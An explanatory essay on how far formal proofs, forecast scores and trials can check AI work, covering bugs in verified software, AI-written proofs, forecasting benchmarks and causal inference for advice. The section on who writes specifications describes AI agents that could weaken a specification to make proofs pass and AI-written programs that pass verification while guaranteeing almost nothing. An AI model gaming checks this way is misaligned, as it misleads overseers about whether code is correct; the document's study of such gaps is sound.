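### What failed in verified systems

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers on random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to eleven development teams. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

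Six of the CompCert bugs were in its front end, which processes the C code before the verified part begins. One of them made a compiled program treat −1 as larger than 1. The proof assumed that the front end's output was correct. Two more bugs arose because CompCert's formal specification of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction, though the next tool in the chain detected the oversized numbers. After about six processor-years of testing, Yang and colleagues had found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's middle part, which optimizes the code and is covered by the proof, but they found bugs in that part of every other compiler they tested.

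A distributed system runs on several computers that have to keep their data consistent even when messages get lost. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months examining three formally verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017).

| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example | Kind of fault |
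|---|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi's server crashed if a request arrived in pieces | Assumption |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification let a server carry out the same request twice | Specification |
| Verification tools | 3 | Incompatible libraries could make a tool accept an incorrect program | Assumption |

One of the eleven bugs in the first row appeared in code that Rocq had generated from a verified program. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server ran out of a particular kind of memory and crashed. The proof did not cover how much memory the program would need.

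IronFleet's program recognized repeated requests, although its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch this feature off, and the altered program still passed verification. If the request were a bank transfer, the customer could pay twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and didn't understand the guarantee to include this feature. They added a comment to the code to clarify this.

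None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, although the team had looked specifically for protocol bugs, which are common in unverified systems. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the pattern is the same as in CompCert.

It appeared again in April 2026 in lean-zip, a verified compression program that Claude wrote with little human guidance. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the bug, which was in Lean's unverified runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime calculated n + 24 and reserved that many bytes of memory. If n was close to the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped around to a small number, like an odometer passing 999,999. The runtime then reserved about 23 bytes and tried to read a vast amount of data into them.

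The tests also found a bug in lean-zip's code for opening archives. A 156-byte file could be labelled as containing several billion gigabytes, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory. Nobody had written a specification for this code. The tests found no memory errors in the verified code.

Lean-zip's main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. Claude chose the size limit, which wasn't a requirement, because it was enough to complete the proof. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it. The theorem would also be true of a program that returned every file unchanged. Lean-zip does compress files and passed the original library's tests, but the theorem doesn't show this.

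All 26 bugs in these systems came from missing or weak specifications or from parts of the systems that the proofs assumed were correct, and none came from a false step in a proof.

### What seL4 assumes

Few projects describe what they take for granted as carefully as seL4. The table summarizes the list in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct | People have reviewed these lines, but no proof covers them |
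| The hardware works as its makers specify | A chip may be faulty, or a cosmic ray may change the memory |
| The assembly code manages the processor's caches and address tables correctly | The processor may use out-of-date data |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code put the microkernel in a correct initial state | A bug may leave it in a state that the proof doesn't cover |
| Memory behaves in the standard way while the microkernel runs | The developers may have missed a condition needed for this |
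| No device that can write directly to memory misbehaves | A faulty driver may make the device overwrite the microkernel |
| The model includes every channel through which secrets could leak | An attacker may learn a secret from how long an operation takes |

The last assumption matters only for the proof that secrets don't leak, and the developers know it is false. That proof covers only the channels in the model, which don't include timing. The developers also assume that the logic is consistent and that Isabelle checked the proof correctly, but they consider the assumptions in the table much more likely to fail.

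A list like this lets a reviewer concentrate on a few small parts instead of thousands of lines of C. But an attacker can use the same list to decide where to look. In 2014 researchers showed that a program can change data in some memory chips just by repeatedly reading neighbouring cells, an attack now known as Rowhammer. The program makes the assumption about hardware false without breaking any of the microkernel's rules.

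### Two old objections

The 1979 paper by DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, was mainly about software. The three thought that a proof about a payroll program would be too long and dull for anyone to discuss, simplify or reuse in the way mathematicians do with interesting proofs. They also thought that the specification of a real system would be about as complicated as the system itself, and that programmers change their programs too often for anyone to keep the proofs up to date.

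Proof assistants have largely answered the first point, because their kernels check every step of a proof, however tedious. The third is also much weaker now, since seL4's developers have updated their proof as the microkernel changed, though this took considerable labour. The objection about specifications has held up best. Fonseca and colleagues found the gap in IronFleet's specification by reading it, experimenting with the program and arguing with its developers, which is the kind of social process that the 1979 paper presented as essential.

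In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. He distinguished a program as an abstract text from the same program running on a machine. A proof can establish what the text implies under the rules of its language, but how a physical machine will behave is an empirical question, so Fetzer concluded that no proof can guarantee a program's performance. Ten computer scientists signed a letter criticizing the journal for publishing the article.

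Fetzer's distinction is correct, and the seL4 developers concede the same point about the physical world. Dickson's criticism of guaranteed safe AI also relies on it. The usual reply is that the distinction applies to all engineering. A calculation can't guarantee that a bridge will stand, because the steel may be defective, but nobody concludes that engineers should stop calculating. CompCert supports this reply. Its proof didn't guarantee correct output, but it apparently eliminated a kind of bug that every other tested compiler had.

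### How well does AI write verified code?

For decades the main objection to verified software was its cost, and AI is now lowering it. Researchers call having AI write programs with proofs "vericoding". Published scores are hard to compare because the tasks differ. *P³* (2026) explains that some benchmarks require a model to write the specification, the code and the proof, some supply the specification, and others supply everything except the proof.

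In September 2025, *A benchmark for vericoding* reported success rates of 82.2% in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean. Dafny and Verus are verification tools that pass many of the proof steps to an automatic solver, while Lean's kernel must check the whole proof. By June 2026, the system described in *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues) could verify 92.7% of the 782 programs in an older Dafny benchmark.

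The Lean results improved even faster. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around an ordinary commercial model. For each of the 189 tasks in the VERINA benchmark, the system proved either that the program meets its specification or that it does not. An earlier system had proved 160 of the tasks and refuted 23, so at least 23 of the tasks had a wrong program or specification.

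Ganguly and colleagues then made a harder test from programs that a tool had translated into Lean from Rust, a language widely used for systems software. A proof about such a program must handle details that mathematicians can ignore. For example, a 32-bit number can't exceed 4,294,967,295, so even adding 1 can fail. The system proved 52.7% of 2,000 statements about these programs, with 30 minutes for each statement. An AI agent had written the statements, and some of the unproved ones may be false.

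*AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026) also translated Rust programs into Lean, but people wrote the specifications for all 159 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 proved 73.0% of the tasks and 50.0% of those about larger programs. The older Claude Opus 4.5 proved only 3.8% under the same conditions. Many of the proofs treat decimal numbers as exact, so they don't show that rounding errors on a real computer are harmless.

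These test programs are short, averaging 171 lines. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic project on liblzma, the library behind the compression tool xz. AI agents proved in Rocq that more than 20 of the library's functions never access memory they shouldn't. The largest function has 338 lines of C, and its proof has 183,268 lines and took 1,595 agent sessions over 70 days. That is over 500 lines of proof per line of C, compared with about 23 for seL4. The team had to rewrite the function's unusual control flow before the tools could handle it, so the proof covers a slightly different version.

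The work exposed a place where the decoder did arithmetic on a null pointer, which the C standard doesn't allow. It would not have exposed the 2024 xz backdoor, which didn't rely on a memory error.

### Who writes the specification?

In the liblzma project, the agents could propose changes to a specification, but a person had to approve each one. Otherwise, an agent could make almost any program pass by weakening the specification whenever a proof was difficult.

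A program can also pass verification because it guarantees very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced another team's method with Claude Opus 4.7 on a set of simple coding tasks, and the Dafny verifier accepted 99.1% of the resulting programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no guarantee about their results, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a named requirement in the specification. For the programs without guarantees, Dafny had checked, for example, that they would finish, but not that their answers were right. The model was following its instructions, since the example in its prompt contained no guarantee either.

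Even a promise that refers to the specification may be too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should find the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the answer not be negative, a program can return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 and pass. In their system, every verified program has a promise tied to a named requirement, but between 11% and 15% of these programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are a likely reason, though the tests don't rule out others.

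Some projects let AI write the specifications as well. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports that agents working on three existing codebases with almost no human help produced over 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. AI-written specifications work well for finding bugs, because a person can confirm a suspected bug by examining the program. The number of theorems is harder to interpret, since some may establish very little.

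The most ambitious attempt so far is by Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*. In five weeks, Hickey used consumer subscriptions to direct a group of Claude agents that produced a compiler, a small operating program and a processor design. The agents wrote the code, specifications and proofs. Hickey read none of the proofs and concentrated on the designs and what the theorems stated.

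To make the statements easier to review, the agents also wrote simplified versions, and Lean checked that each one follows from the full statement. For a sorting program, a simplified version might be that the input 3, 1, 2 gives 1, 2, 3. The reader can then be sure of that result. But a simplified version can leave things out, and this example doesn't show whether the full specification requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input for every list.

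Hickey reports that in the first version of the processor submitted for manufacture, 288 of the 902 one-bit memory cells came from designs that Lean had checked. The rest came from designs that agents wrote in an ordinary hardware language. Other tools, including SAT solvers, checked some of the links between the design and the circuit. No finished chip exists yet. Hickey has decades of experience with formal methods, so the project doesn't show whether an ordinary programmer would notice a missing requirement.

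## Can forecasts be checked in bulk?

A kernel can check a proof about a program before anyone runs the program, but nobody can check a forecast until the event happens or the deadline passes. Even then, one outcome is usually weak evidence of whether the forecast was good.

On November 3, 2026, Annie Andrews won a US Senate race in South Carolina. According to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), the company's forecasters had given her a 30% chance the day before, and the prediction market Polymarket had given her 26%. Her win doesn't refute either forecast, because events with a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten, and a single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%.

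A single outcome can still be evidence about which forecaster is better. If one forecaster says 50%, another says 1% and the event happens, the first gave it 50 times as much probability and deserves more trust next time. But 30% is only 1.15 times as much as 26%, so Andrews's win is only weak evidence that one forecaster is better than the other. To compare forecasters this close together, people have to score many forecasts.

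### Rewarding honest probabilities

The most common score comes from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over all the questions, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

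Squaring the difference gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Suppose the score were the plain difference, with lower scores being better, and a forecaster believed an event had a 60% chance. Reporting 60% would score 0.4 if the event happened and 0.6 if it didn't, or 0.48 on average. Reporting 100% would score 0 if the event happened and 1 if it didn't, or 0.40 on average, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating.

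A proper scoring rule is one under which reporting your real belief gives the best expected score. To see that the Brier score is proper, call the belief p and the report q. The forecaster expects to lose (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can't change the last term. The term before it is smallest when q equals p, so forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting what they believe. With a belief of 60%, reporting 60% gives an expected loss of 0.24, while reporting 80% gives 0.28.

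Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes more severely, and the penalty has no upper limit. Either rule can fail to encourage honest forecasts in a contest that rewards only the winner, because an extreme forecast may have a better chance of finishing first.

### Calibrated but uninformative

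A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. It's easy to be calibrated without knowing much. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed how to separate the two qualities. Sort the forecasts into groups that gave the same probability, and find how often the event happened in each group. Then:

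Brier score = calibration error − informativeness + uncertainty

The calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and its observed frequency. Informativeness, which Murphy called "resolution", is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. Larger groups count for more in both averages. Uncertainty depends only on the events. It is the overall frequency times one minus that frequency, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

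The table compares four forecasters. On half the days the chance of rain is 10%, and on the other half it is 50%.

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Informativeness | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 10% on the drier days, 50% on the others | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 0% on the drier days, 60% on the others | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 100% whenever it will rain, 0% otherwise | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |

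The overconfident forecaster in the third row still scores better than the calibrated one in the first, because telling the two kinds of day apart improves its score by more than its calibration error worsens it.

Raw scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare because some sets are more uncertain than others. A person who always says 2% for events that happen 2% of the time scores about 0.02 without any skill. A good average also doesn't show which forecasts were good. The forecaster in the first row gets the chance of rain wrong every day but still passes a calibration check. In a formal proof, by contrast, the checker can identify the line that failed.

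### How many questions does it take?

Suppose the true chance of every event is p. A perfect forecaster says p and a rival says p + d. By the formula for the expected loss, the rival's score is worse by d² on average. But luck makes the difference between their scores vary from question to question, with a standard deviation of 2d√(p(1 − p)). Averaging over n independent questions divides this by √n, which gives the standard error. The expected gap equals two standard errors when

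d² = 4d√(p(1 − p)) / √n, so n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

With that many questions, the perfect forecaster has about a 98% chance of getting the better score.

| True chance | Rival's forecast | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 96 |
| 60% | 70% | 384 |
| 60% | 65% | 1,536 |
| 1% | 2% | 1,584 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 15,984 |

If a rival forecaster's error is half as large, it takes four times as many questions to detect. Forecasts of rare events need especially many. A forecast of 2% instead of 1% doubles the stated risk, which could matter a great deal to an insurer or a government, but it takes about 1,600 questions to find out which forecast is right.

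The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of only 0.05, then 384 questions are worth about as much as 19 independent ones, and adding more questions could never raise the equivalent number above 20.

The Senate forecasts illustrate both problems. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts, scored 16 races and reported a Brier score of 0.086 for its own forecasters against 0.101 for Polymarket, assuming that the Democrat would win the undecided race in Alaska. Even if the races were independent, 16 would only be enough to reliably tell a perfect forecaster from someone who is certain about outcomes that are really 50-50. The races weren't independent, since a national swing or a shared polling error affects many states at once. Good Judgment published both forecasts for Iowa, Kansas, Ohio, Michigan and South Carolina. In all five,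 its forecasters gave the Democrat a higher chance than Polymarket did, and the Democrat won. Those five races account for roughly all of its lead, so the result may reflect one good judgement about how well Democrats would do overall, rather than skill at judging each race.

Forecasts about distant events are even harder to check, because nobody can wait for the outcomes. In 2022, 169 people took part in a tournament about long-term risks to humanity, including pandemics and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 near-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. Experts in the relevant subjects did about as well overall as superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records in earlier tournaments. But 38 independent yes-or-no questions with chances near 50% could reliably reveal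 only errors of about 32 percentage points or more, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference in skill. It is also unclear whether people who are right about the next three years are right about the year 2100.

### Who decides what happened?

To score a forecast, somebody has to establish whether the event happened. In 2025 Polymarket ran a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. That June he attended a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers. Several news outlets called the outfit a suit, but many traders disagreed. Trading on the question had exceeded $200 million. Polymarket left such disputes to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token, who decided that Zelenskyy had not worn a suit.

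Nobody had defined "suit" precisely enough to settle the case in advance, as a formal proof would require, and no judge was as impartial as the kernel that checks a proof. Critics of the vote complained that the token holders who voted could also have bets on the result.

A better rule might have been to answer "yes" if at least two of three named newspapers called the outfit a suit. Anyone could then look up the answer, but this rule replaces the original question with one about newspapers, so it raises the same problem of faithfulness as a formal statement does. Organizers can also cancel a question they can't settle fairly. The forecasting site Metaculus cancelled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 tournament for AI systems.

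Errors in a test's recorded answers distort the scoring of forecasts most when the events are rare. Suppose 5% of the recorded answers are wrong at random. Events with a 1% chance would then appear to happen about 6% of the time. A forecaster who correctly said 1% would look overconfident, while one who said 6% would look well calibrated.

### Looking for contradictions

Some checks don't require knowing the outcome. If a forecaster gives both the Republicans and the Democrats a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election, at least one of the forecasts is wrong. Someone could make a guaranteed profit from a bookmaker with these beliefs by selling him two tickets for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the Republicans win and the other paying $1 if the Democrats win. The seller would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

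Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a test. They used ten rules of probability, including these:

- The chances of an event happening and of it not happening add up to 100%.
- Two wordings of the same question get the same answer.
- The chance of P, times the chance of Q if P happens, equals the chance that both happen.

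The researchers had an AI model write sets of related questions, put each question to a forecaster separately, and calculated the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. A set failed if the contradiction was at least as bad as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the first rule on 58% of the sets based on questions from forecasting sites, and the second on 56%.

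Models that contradicted themselves less also tended to forecast better. On the same source of questions, the size of a model's violations of the third rule correlated at 0.92 with its Brier score. But the correlation for the first rule was 0.60 there and −0.36 on questions from news articles, so some checks are poor guides to accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested only a few models, and they acknowledge that better models may simply be better at both tasks.

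Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that answered related questions and adjusted its answers to make them more consistent. This made it more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably on the others, and it didn't reliably improve its forecasts of real events. A forecaster can also satisfy the rules without being accurate. Always answering 50% satisfies the first two, and treating one detailed but false story about 2028 as certain satisfies all ten.

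A contradiction therefore shows that at least one forecast must change, but not which one. Mercury's orbit similarly refuted a set of premises without showing that Newton's law was the false one. Finding no contradictions shows only that the forecasts could all be right together. Checking for contradictions is still useful for long-range questions, and Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 such checks on questions that won't have answers until 2028.

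### Predicting what other forecasters will say

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes another way to reward effort on questions without answers. The method divides skilled forecasters into separate teams and rewards each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. If you expect the other team to work hard and get close to the truth, your best strategy is to look for the truth too.

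They tested the method on questions that did have answers. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for later that month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers told one group that the most accurate forecasters would win $100 each. A second group could win the same prize by coming closest to a panel of superforecasters. The third group's prizes went to people drawn at random.

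The scores below compare typical errors with the average in the third group, and lower is better.

| Group | Median score |
|---|---|
| Prize for accuracy | −0.53 |
| Prize for matching the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Prize by lottery | −0.34 |
| 17 superforecasters | −0.87 |

The first two groups did about equally well, and both did better than the third. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better than the group rewarded for matching. The results show that rewarding people for matching a skilled panel can motivate them about as well as a real score when the questions are short-term. It is harder to tell whether this works as well for questions about the next century, since the panel may know little about them.

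Karger and colleagues discuss several weaknesses. If everyone expects the others to be lazy and write 0, 0 is the best answer. Friends on opposite teams can agree on their answers in advance. A forecaster who has found an obscure but important article has a reason to ignore it if the other team probably hasn't seen it. Large teams help with this last problem. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%.

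Large teams don't correct a mistake that everyone shares. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous list of open questions in mathematics, that year. The Riemann hypothesis is on the list, and in November Alpöge released the proof found with Claude. One surprise doesn't refute a 5% forecast, but Alexander adds that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Under reciprocal scoring, someone who believed the chance was 50% would have scored better by saying 5%.

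### Why tests on past events leak

An AI model can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon, so large samples are practical. The quickest test is a backtest, which uses past events because the outcomes are already known. The model has to forecast as if the date were, say, January 2025.

A model tested on past questions may already know the answers. Its training data may include later news, and a web search may return an old page that someone has since updated. According to *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), telling a model to forget what it learned after a certain date doesn't reproduce real ignorance. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. If a backtest run in 2026 includes only questions with known answers, and one asks whether something will happen before 2040, the answer must be yes.

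Live tests avoid these leaks. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested four AI models on all 104 matches of the tournament. Before each kick-off, the models searched for evidence and gave the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. This produced 416 forecasts, but only 104 results to check them against. By the calculation above, 104 independent yes-or-no questions can reliably reveal only errors of about 20 percentage points or more.

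### AI forecasters against the best people

The best-known live test is *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024). It regularly adds questions about events that haven't happened yet. Some come from databases of things such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

AI systems have quickly caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In October 2025, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 against 0.081 for superforecasters, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models with searches for recent information,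 and it ranked above superforecasters on the market questions.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. They normally discuss questions in teams. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but it is right about the date, and the Forecasting Research Institute also warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. The newest models and the superforecasters answered none of the same questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

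Rankings can also change as more answers come in. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary list. By April, three of them had fallen behind, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

A subtler problem is that forecasters see the market's price when they answer a market question. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated what someone would score by copying the price. The maximum score is 100, and always answering 50% scores 50.

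| Forecaster, on market questions | Score |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Many entries thus get most of their score from the traders. Dominus also compared 527 entries with the price on the day the forecasts were due, and 442 did significantly worse. This standard is hard to meet because the price in the question was ten days older. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters both did better than the later price, but a few of 527 entries should do so by luck, and neither result is significant after correcting for this. The superforecasters' result is based on only 57 market questions.

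Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison, in which current forecasters answer the same questions as the bots and the bots can't see their answers. It picks the ten best bots using a separate set of questions and combines their forecasts, then does the same for ten professional forecasters. The score is based on the logarithmic rule. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and 0 means they gave it the same probability. The table shows the averages from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

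| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in the summer was far too small to be statistically significant, but this doesn't prove that the teams are equal. In the spring, when they shared 99 questions, the margin of error ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been better. Individual professionals also took the top four places in the summer, ahead of every bot. Adding more bots to the team didn't help. Wilson found that a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

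People and bots compete directly in the Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 a bot was leading the summer edition and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of these systems, but had written only a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

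## Can advice be checked when the alternative never happened?

Anyone can score an election forecast once the votes are counted, but advice is harder to score. Suppose a woman takes a job in another city because a chatbot recommended it, and two years later she is happy there. To judge the advice, she would also need to know how those two years would have gone if she had stayed, and she can never observe that counterfactual outcome.

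### Two potential outcomes

Statisticians describe each person as having two potential outcomes, Y(1) if the person follows the advice and Y(0) if they don't. The effect of the advice on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the "fundamental problem of causal inference".

*Problem of causal inference* gives the example of a patient named Joyce, who would live for another four years with the standard treatment but only one year with a new operation. If she has the operation, her family may be grateful for that year, although she would have lived three years longer with the standard treatment. The result alone therefore doesn't show whether the advice was good. A patient can also die after good advice, in an operation that was by far the safest option.

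People often judge decisions by their results anyway, which psychologists call outcome bias. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes an experiment with 3,793 adults that tested whether AI advice reduces outcome bias and three other biases. The effect depended on the bias and on how the AI presented its advice.

We sometimes feel sure about the counterfactual. If you flick a switch and the light comes on, you assume that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. Holland points out that this is an assumption, and that you would doubt it if the light had been going on and off by itself. What he calls the scientific solution is to assume that things behave now as they did before. His statistical solution is to estimate the average effect over many people instead of the effect on one person.

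### What a perfect trial can't show

Suppose researchers run a perfect trial with an unlimited number of patients, using a coin flip to decide who gets the treatment. If 60% recover with it and 40% without it, the average gain is 20 percentage points. The trial doesn't show that the treatment helps one patient in five and harms nobody.

Suppose that in a trial, 60% of patients recover with the treatment and 40% recover without it. Let a be the share of patients who would recover either way. The treatment then helps 60% − a of patients, who recover only if they get it, and harms 40% − a, who recover only if they don't. The trial results are consistent with any value of a from 0% to 40%.

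| Recover either way | Helped | Harmed | Don't recover either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| 0% | 60% | 40% | 0% |

All three rows would produce the same trial results. The share helped can range from 20% to 60%, and the share harmed from 0% to 40%.

*Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) gives the general formula. If a share μ₁ recovers with the treatment and μ₀ without it, the share harmed is at least max(μ₀ − μ₁, 0) and at most min(μ₀, 1 − μ₁). Randomization can't narrow this range, because it doesn't show how a person's outcome with the treatment relates to their outcome without it.

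Knowing more about the patients can sometimes show whether a treatment harms any of them. Suppose half the patients are young, and all of them recover with the treatment and 80% without it. Among the older half, 20% recover with it and none without it. The overall recovery rates are still 60% and 40%, but now we know that the treatment harms nobody, because every young patient recovers with it and no older patient would have recovered without it.

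### Checking a policy instead of a person

The average effect is still useful to anyone who advises many people. When a coin flip determines who gets a treatment, the two groups are alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured. The recovery rate in the treated group is then a good estimate of the average Y(1) for everyone, and the rate in the other group is a good estimate of the average Y(0).

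Without the coin, we can conclude much less from the same numbers. Suppose half the patients chose the treatment, and 60% of them recovered, compared with 40% of the others. Anywhere from none to all of the others might have recovered with the treatment. The average effect could be anything from a loss of 40 percentage points to a gain of 60. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) explains that without further assumptions, this range always includes zero. The records therefore can't show whether the treatment does more good than harm.

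Old records become much more informative if we know how likely each person was to get each option. We can then estimate the results of a policy that nobody has tried, using a method called inverse-probability weighting:

estimated average outcome = (1/n) × Σ [aᵢ = π(xᵢ)] × yᵢ / p(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Here n is the number of people in the records. For person i, xᵢ is the information recorded about them beforehand, aᵢ is the option they got and yᵢ is the outcome. The new policy would have given them option π(xᵢ). The square bracket equals 1 if they got that option and 0 if they didn't, so the sum includes only people whose option matches the new policy's choice. The term p(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the chance that someone with information xᵢ would get option aᵢ.

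For example, suppose a clinic gave a drug to 80 of its 100 severe cases and 20 of its 100 mild ones. Among the treated patients, 32 severe cases and 18 mild ones recovered, a recovery rate of 50%. To estimate the rate if the clinic had treated everyone, we weight each treated patient by 1 divided by their chance of getting the drug. A severe case had an 80% chance, so each treated one counts as 1.25 patients. A mild case had a 20% chance, so each treated one counts as 5. The estimate is (32 × 1.25 + 18 × 5) / 200, or 65%. The simple rate was too low because severe cases made up 80% of the treated patients but only half of all patients.

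The method fails if the records leave out something that affected both the choice and the outcome. If the doctors also avoided giving the drug to patients who looked frail, and didn't record the frailty, 65% is probably too high. The method also fails if the clinic never gave the drug to some group, because there is nobody to count. If people in a group had a one in 1,000 chance of getting it, a single lucky recovery counts as 1,000. Finally, the method fails if one person's outcome depends on what other people do. Old trips may show that a back road is fast, but the road will be slow if a navigation app sends everyone there.

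No program can list a doctor's unrecorded reasons the way Lean lists a theorem's axioms, so people who use this method have to argue about whether its assumptions are true.

### Trials of AI assistance

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly divided 105,934 women into two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, an AI system assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

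| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that the screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom the screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether the rate in the first row was no more than 20% higher with AI. It was 12% lower, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI passed this test but may not have reduced these cancers at all. The difference in the second row is statistically significant. Detecting more tumours that would never have caused trouble could also raise that percentage, but this explanation is less likely because the improvement was in invasive cancers. Even so, nobody can say which women in the AI group would have had a cancer missed without AI.

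Advice about running a business is more open-ended. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. In 2023 the researchers gave 322 of them a WhatsApp assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-4. The other 318 got a business guide so that both groups received something, though people rarely use such guides. The owners then reported their revenue and profits in four surveys over about two months.

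The researchers detected no average effect. But according to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the assistant made owners who had been doing badly before the trial do nearly 10% worse. Those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%, though this figure is less certain. The researchers had preregistered the comparison between the two groups.

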